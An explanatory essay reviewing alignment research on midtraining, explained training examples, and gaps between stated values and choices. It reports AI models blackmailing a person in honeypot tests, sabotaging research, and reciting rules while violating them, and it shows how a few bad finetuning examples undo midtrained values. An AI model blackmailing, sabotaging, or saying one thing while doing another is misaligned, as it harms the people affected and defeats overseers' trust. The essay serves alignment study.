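Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The reasons here are the explanations that a user can read, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate hidden thinking for these datasets.

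The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, though, because the extra instructions also changed what the assistant valued and what it did besides refusing. In one of the resulting responses that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the AI plans to document an unfair decision and object to it through proper channels. The plainer responses also included some reasons. In the one they quote, the AI refuses to sabotage a rival partly because that would compromise its integrity. So they compared some reasoning with more reasoning, and the better set also showed somewhat better conduct.

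### Advice to somebody else

The last row of the table comes from conversations in which the user, not the AI, has the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. In an example chosen at random, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant asks why an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers in 2019. It suggests immediate automatic action only for measures that are easy to reverse, and points out that hospitals depend on the grid in a heat wave.

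Three million tokens of this advice improved behavior on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling them. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of behavior. Training on test-like scenarios seems to generalize less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

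The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each reply under instructions based on Anthropic's constitution, then a new copy of Claude compared the draft with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the draft. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, not much better than with no added training. When they skipped a step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result.

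The rewriter was free to change the advice, the reasons and the tone, so the researchers can't tell which change caused the result. But the result should worry anyone who plans to select text with a value rubric. A well-behaved model wrote the unrewritten replies under sensible instructions, and most would probably score well for good values. If so, a judge that rates pages from 0 to 5 might give nearly the same score to text that teaches a lot and text that teaches almost nothing.

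### Documents about a constitution, and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on text that looks more like pretraining data: synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They then trained it on a modest amount of ordinary chat data. With a large set of these documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than 22% because it covers only blackmail and this model had little safety training, so the results don't show that the advice worked better than the documents.

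The constitution doesn't discuss these test scenarios, and the stories weren't about blackmail, so the model must have applied something more general. But the instructions for writing the documents allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations, provided Claude behaved well in them, and the stories narrate an AI's choices. The documents therefore mixed descriptions, demonstrations and reasons, as those of Tice and colleagues did.

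About 12,000 of the stories, totaling 30 million tokens, were meant to show good mental health. The AI characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations, and the narration describes what they think and feel. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that psychological health matters, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work equally well. They didn't publish a comparison with stories of the same length about people or about a different kind of AI, such as a kind but anxious one. The fiction that Tice and colleagues used had a much smaller effect, in a smaller model.

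The model learned the constitution less well when the Anthropic researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, though the difference was only slight on open-ended questions about how it would behave. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while new facts in a chat may instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up. Documents may not have the same advantage for attitudes. In the experiment on reactions to a late bus, text shifted models most when it appeared as their own replies.

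The model also didn't fully apply the lesson to itself. After training on the documents, it answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks. The same gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage research when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name.

All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments exactly. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

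### A charter for trading ships

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented setting to control what models could already know. AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a charter. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. Among qualifying crews, the one with the fewest runs that year goes first. The clerk breaks ties by the longest wait since the last assignment, then by the most deferrals that quarter, and finally by registry rank. The charter has no rule about cost, so a clerk who wants profit and picks the cheapest crew will often choose a different one.

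The researchers midtrained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, some on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and some on unrelated text. All the models then had general assistant training and a final round of finetuning on 8,192 assignments. The answers in that round named the crew without giving reasons. In most runs the examples were ambiguous because the charter and profit favored the same crew. The test used cases where they favored different crews, and the charter's choice cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

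The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, picked the charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Final finetuning | Midtrained on unrelated text | Midtrained on charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| All examples ambiguous | 37% | 90% |
| 2% of examples favor profit over the charter | 5% | 13% |
| 2% of examples favor the charter over profit | 77% | 92% |
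| All examples favor the charter over profit | 98% | 98% |

When the finetuning examples fit more than one motive, the documents determined which one the model learned. But 164 conflicting examples were enough to reduce the share of choices that followed the charter from 90% to 13%, and increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised it only to 17%. Conflicting examples had less effect after midtraining on the documents about profit, where the share of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of the examples favored the charter.

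Of the finetuning examples, 98% fit either motive, so they gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. The other 2% distinguished between the motives, and all of them favored profit. In the middle column, a few examples that distinguished between the motives were enough to move a model that had never read about the charter from 37% to 5% or to 77%. The result is still evidence against the hope that early documents will protect a model's values from later training, but it doesn't mean that one bad example outweighs 49 good ones.

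Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared when Baines and colleagues finetuned on data in which 80% of the examples were still ambiguous and the rest favored each motive in equal numbers.

### Rules the model never saw in use

A charter is useful to a developer if the model also follows the parts that finetuning didn't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues therefore finetuned models entirely on examples where the charter took priority over profit, but where two of its seven clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break by deferrals, never decided the outcome. The models learned the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On the two clauses that never decided the outcome, charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 26% to 37%.

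Those documents included worked examples, in which a clerk applies a clause to particular crews. In one memo, four crews tie on runs and waiting time, and Pearltide wins with four deferrals to Quartzwind's three. The researchers replaced the worked examples for the two clauses with descriptive text of the same token count, such as a memo explaining why deferrals matter and when to consult them.

They write that this reduced the gain from midtraining "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which is ambiguous. GLM followed the two clauses about 44% of the time if it kept 73% of its 34-point gain, or about 28% if it lost 73%. For Gemma, the two readings give about 30% and 33%. On either reading, models learned less from descriptions alone than from descriptions mixed with examples.

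In a separate run with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and ambiguous finetuning, Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for the whole charter. The model picked the charter's crew 65% of the time after midtraining on the usual documents, 37% after descriptions alone, and 22% after unrelated text. Descriptions alone therefore gave about a third of the full gain over unrelated text. For the profit motive, removing the worked examples made almost no difference (79% against 81% for the profitable choice). Perhaps a model can learn "choose the cheapest" from a description but needs worked examples to learn a procedure with seven clauses. The profit motive was also easier to teach because the models already leaned toward profit.

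The two kinds of document were not fully distinct, because the descriptive memo includes a short hypothetical about Nettlewave, with three deferrals, and Pinewake, with one. Ordinary writers also give examples when they explain a rule, so web pages that describe values without an example may be fairly rare outside sermons.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups found that correct choices without much explanation taught their models mainly what to do in the cases shown, and that documents added something the choices didn't. Both also got good results from combining documents with later training that pushed the same way, and Kutasov and colleagues say that doing both seems to be the most effective strategy.

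They disagree most about whether a model will act on principles in cases that nobody has demonstrated. Part of the explanation may be that pretraining had already taught Anthropic's models a great deal about blackmail, including how a decent character would treat Kyle. The constitution documents may have made the models more likely to answer as such a character. But even a decent character could not work out from first principles that the crew with more deferrals goes first, so the unseen clauses test whether a model remembers and applies an arbitrary rule. Honesty about an invoice seems closer to Kyle's case, whereas a company's refund policy is more like the charter.

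The later training also differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this study targeted harmlessness, so it reinforced the documents' lesson, and their benefits lasted through it. Kutasov and colleagues didn't report what happens when some later examples reward the wrong conduct. When Baines and colleagues replaced finetuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, without written thinking, the charter model's lead over the comparison model shrank to 8 points and both mostly chose profit.

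An experiment in an appendix to *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closer to Anthropic's conditions. Baines and colleagues repeated part of Chloe Li and colleagues' work on model spec midtraining, which also measures blackmail and similar behavior by AI agents. The finetuning examples included written reasoning. Most showed the right conduct, but the researchers replaced some with examples of the opposite conduct. The rates of misaligned behavior in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were as follows.

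| Share of finetuning examples showing bad conduct | Finetuning alone | Midtraining on the spec, then finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | Higher than with midtraining | 67% |

Here the documents reduced the effect of a few bad examples but didn't prevent it. When 20% of the examples were bad, the midtrained model had returned to the rate it had before either kind of training. Qwen3, a newer model, deteriorated more slowly and returned to its starting rate only at 80%. So some of the fragility remains even with familiar values, explained answers and mostly good examples, though it is less extreme than with the ships.

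Model size may matter too. Midtraining had no effect on the ships task in a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose, but it worked in the larger models. Claude models are probably larger than any that Baines and colleagues used. The researchers trained most of their models only once, and they say that the big developers probably have better methods than the public ones they copied. According to them, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to fade during training on reasoning, and that midtraining did not clearly improve results on more realistic tests of chat and agents.

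### The same conduct for different reasons

Li and colleagues also ran a test that kept the conduct fixed and changed the reason for it. Some models were first trained on documents that tied the assistant's liking for cream cheese to affordability, and others on documents that tied it to America. The models were then finetuned on examples in which the assistant likes cream cheese. If the reason matters, a model that learned to like cream cheese because it is cheap should come to favor cheap things in general.

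When Baines and colleagues repeated this test, they noted that documents about affordability might make a model favor cheap things by themselves. To separate that effect, they calculated

[T(documents, examples) − T(no documents, examples)] − [T(documents, no examples) − T(no documents, no examples)],

where T measures how strongly the model shows the broader trait. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Across six models and two reasons, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. The model with the strongest effect for affordability showed none for America, and the model with the strongest effect for America showed none for affordability.

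Stated reasons can therefore change what a model learns from the same examples, but not reliably at this scale. Results outside alignment are similar. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), only one method of training on written explanations consistently beat training on answers alone. That method measured errors in the answer and the explanation separately, so that the answer kept enough weight. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that explanations helped considerably on some difficult tasks, but helped less on easier ones and sometimes distracted the model.

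A model can also learn to give better-sounding reasons without improving its judgment. The Gemma model that learned to write moral arguments got worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tried letting the reward shape the model's private thinking as well as its visible answer. This recovered about 2 points on the fables, but the model still scored below the untrained one and became more likely to side with whoever was telling the story. For Claude's advice, by contrast, a separate copy of a capable model checked each explanation against a written standard.

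### Moral words in the training text

The best of Anthropic's test-like responses use a lot of moral vocabulary. In the response that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the AI writes about its "ethical obligations", a "profound ethical dilemma" and an injustice. Training on responses like this reduced misaligned actions from 22% to about 3%, so a model can learn good conduct from text that uses moral words. A developer who dropped every page containing the word "ethical" would lose pages like this.

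Moral vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the success either. The quoted response from the weaker dataset mentions an "ethical imperative" and integrity. The assistant's advice about the power grid uses hardly any such words but gives many moral reasons, such as the customers who lost power and the hospitals that might lose it. A model that chose blackmail had also called its plan an "ethical gray area" before going ahead. These are single excerpts, and there are no published counts of moral words in the different datasets.

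After training on the advice, the model rejected blackmailing Kyle as manipulative and unethical. If the power-grid conversation is typical of that training, the model used far more moral vocabulary in the test than it had seen there. It may have picked up the style earlier. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that models trained on human preferences use a richer moral vocabulary in their moral explanations than base models or models tuned for coding, whatever their size. Moral words in a model's answer may therefore reflect its post-training more than how it reached the decision.

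No published experiment seems to vary the moral vocabulary of training text while keeping the conduct and reasons the same. The closest is a small test by Baines and colleagues, who added phrases to the bare answers in the ships task. Some phrases were neutral, such as a note that the AI clerk was online, and others attributed the decision to the charter. Neither kind strongly affected how often the model followed the charter in new cases. But the charter is a rulebook, not a moral concept, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of words like "duty".

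To run the missing experiment, a developer could take a set like Anthropic's advice and have a model prepare four versions of each reply. All four would recommend the same action. Two would include the reasons and two would not, and one version in each pair would add moral verdicts, as Passage 1 adds "wrong" and "duty" to Dan's lift. Someone would have to check the rewrites carefully, because some moral words also convey facts. If "you would be cheating your tenant" becomes "that would not be ideal", the reply loses the reason along with the moral word. The developer would also need neutral padding to keep the lengths equal.

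### Stated values and actual choices

The ships experiment shows why a developer can't rely on asking a model about its values. After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter model still recited the clauses when asked how it would pick a crew, and said it preferred following rules to making money. Its answers were almost indistinguishable from those of the model that followed the charter 90% of the time. Some models trained with reinforcement learning and written thinking quoted phrases from the charter while weighing the crews, but then picked the profitable one. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

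Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they give in answer to general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between stated values and choices in ten leading models and 47 people in the United States. Each model and person filled in a standard questionnaire about the ten values in Schwartz's theory, then chose among possible actions in situations taken from Reddit posts. The questionnaire and the choices each gave a profile of ten numbers, one per value. The correlation between the two profiles averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 is a perfect match.

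Four models were asked to pick the action that expressed a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time, so the models weren't simply failing to recognize the values. The four models did somewhat worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6 points, for one model on one value.

The low correlations may have causes other than hypocrisy. Somebody who cares most about adventure may still advise a stranger to build up savings, because that is good advice for the person asking. Language models also wrote the options, and may have written better actions for some values than for others. People gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time, so some of their gap is noise.

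How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, for pairs drawn from a list of 16, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, because its weak preferences no longer counted. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, since the models rarely took a side.

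The same model can thus look inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on the options it gets. Its choices may still be firm, as they were in the ships task, where it had to name a crew. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values in its instructions to try to bring its choices closer to that ranking. This didn't work reliably, and it moved Claude models' choices further away. A list of 16 values may be too abstract to settle a particular dilemma.

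In most of these tests the model faces no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to add them, in which 20 models from ten companies had to perform the tasks they picked. In one part, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then did the one it chose. The models had similar preferences, such as avoiding obscene questions. But these were preferences about work, so the study doesn't show whether a model that praises honesty will be honest when that has bad consequences for it.

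In the ships task, following the charter costs money, although not the model's own. After ambiguous finetuning, or finetuning that always favored the charter, the charter models kept choosing the charter's crew as Baines and colleagues raised its price. The model that had seen 164 profitable exceptions followed the charter much less often as the premium grew.
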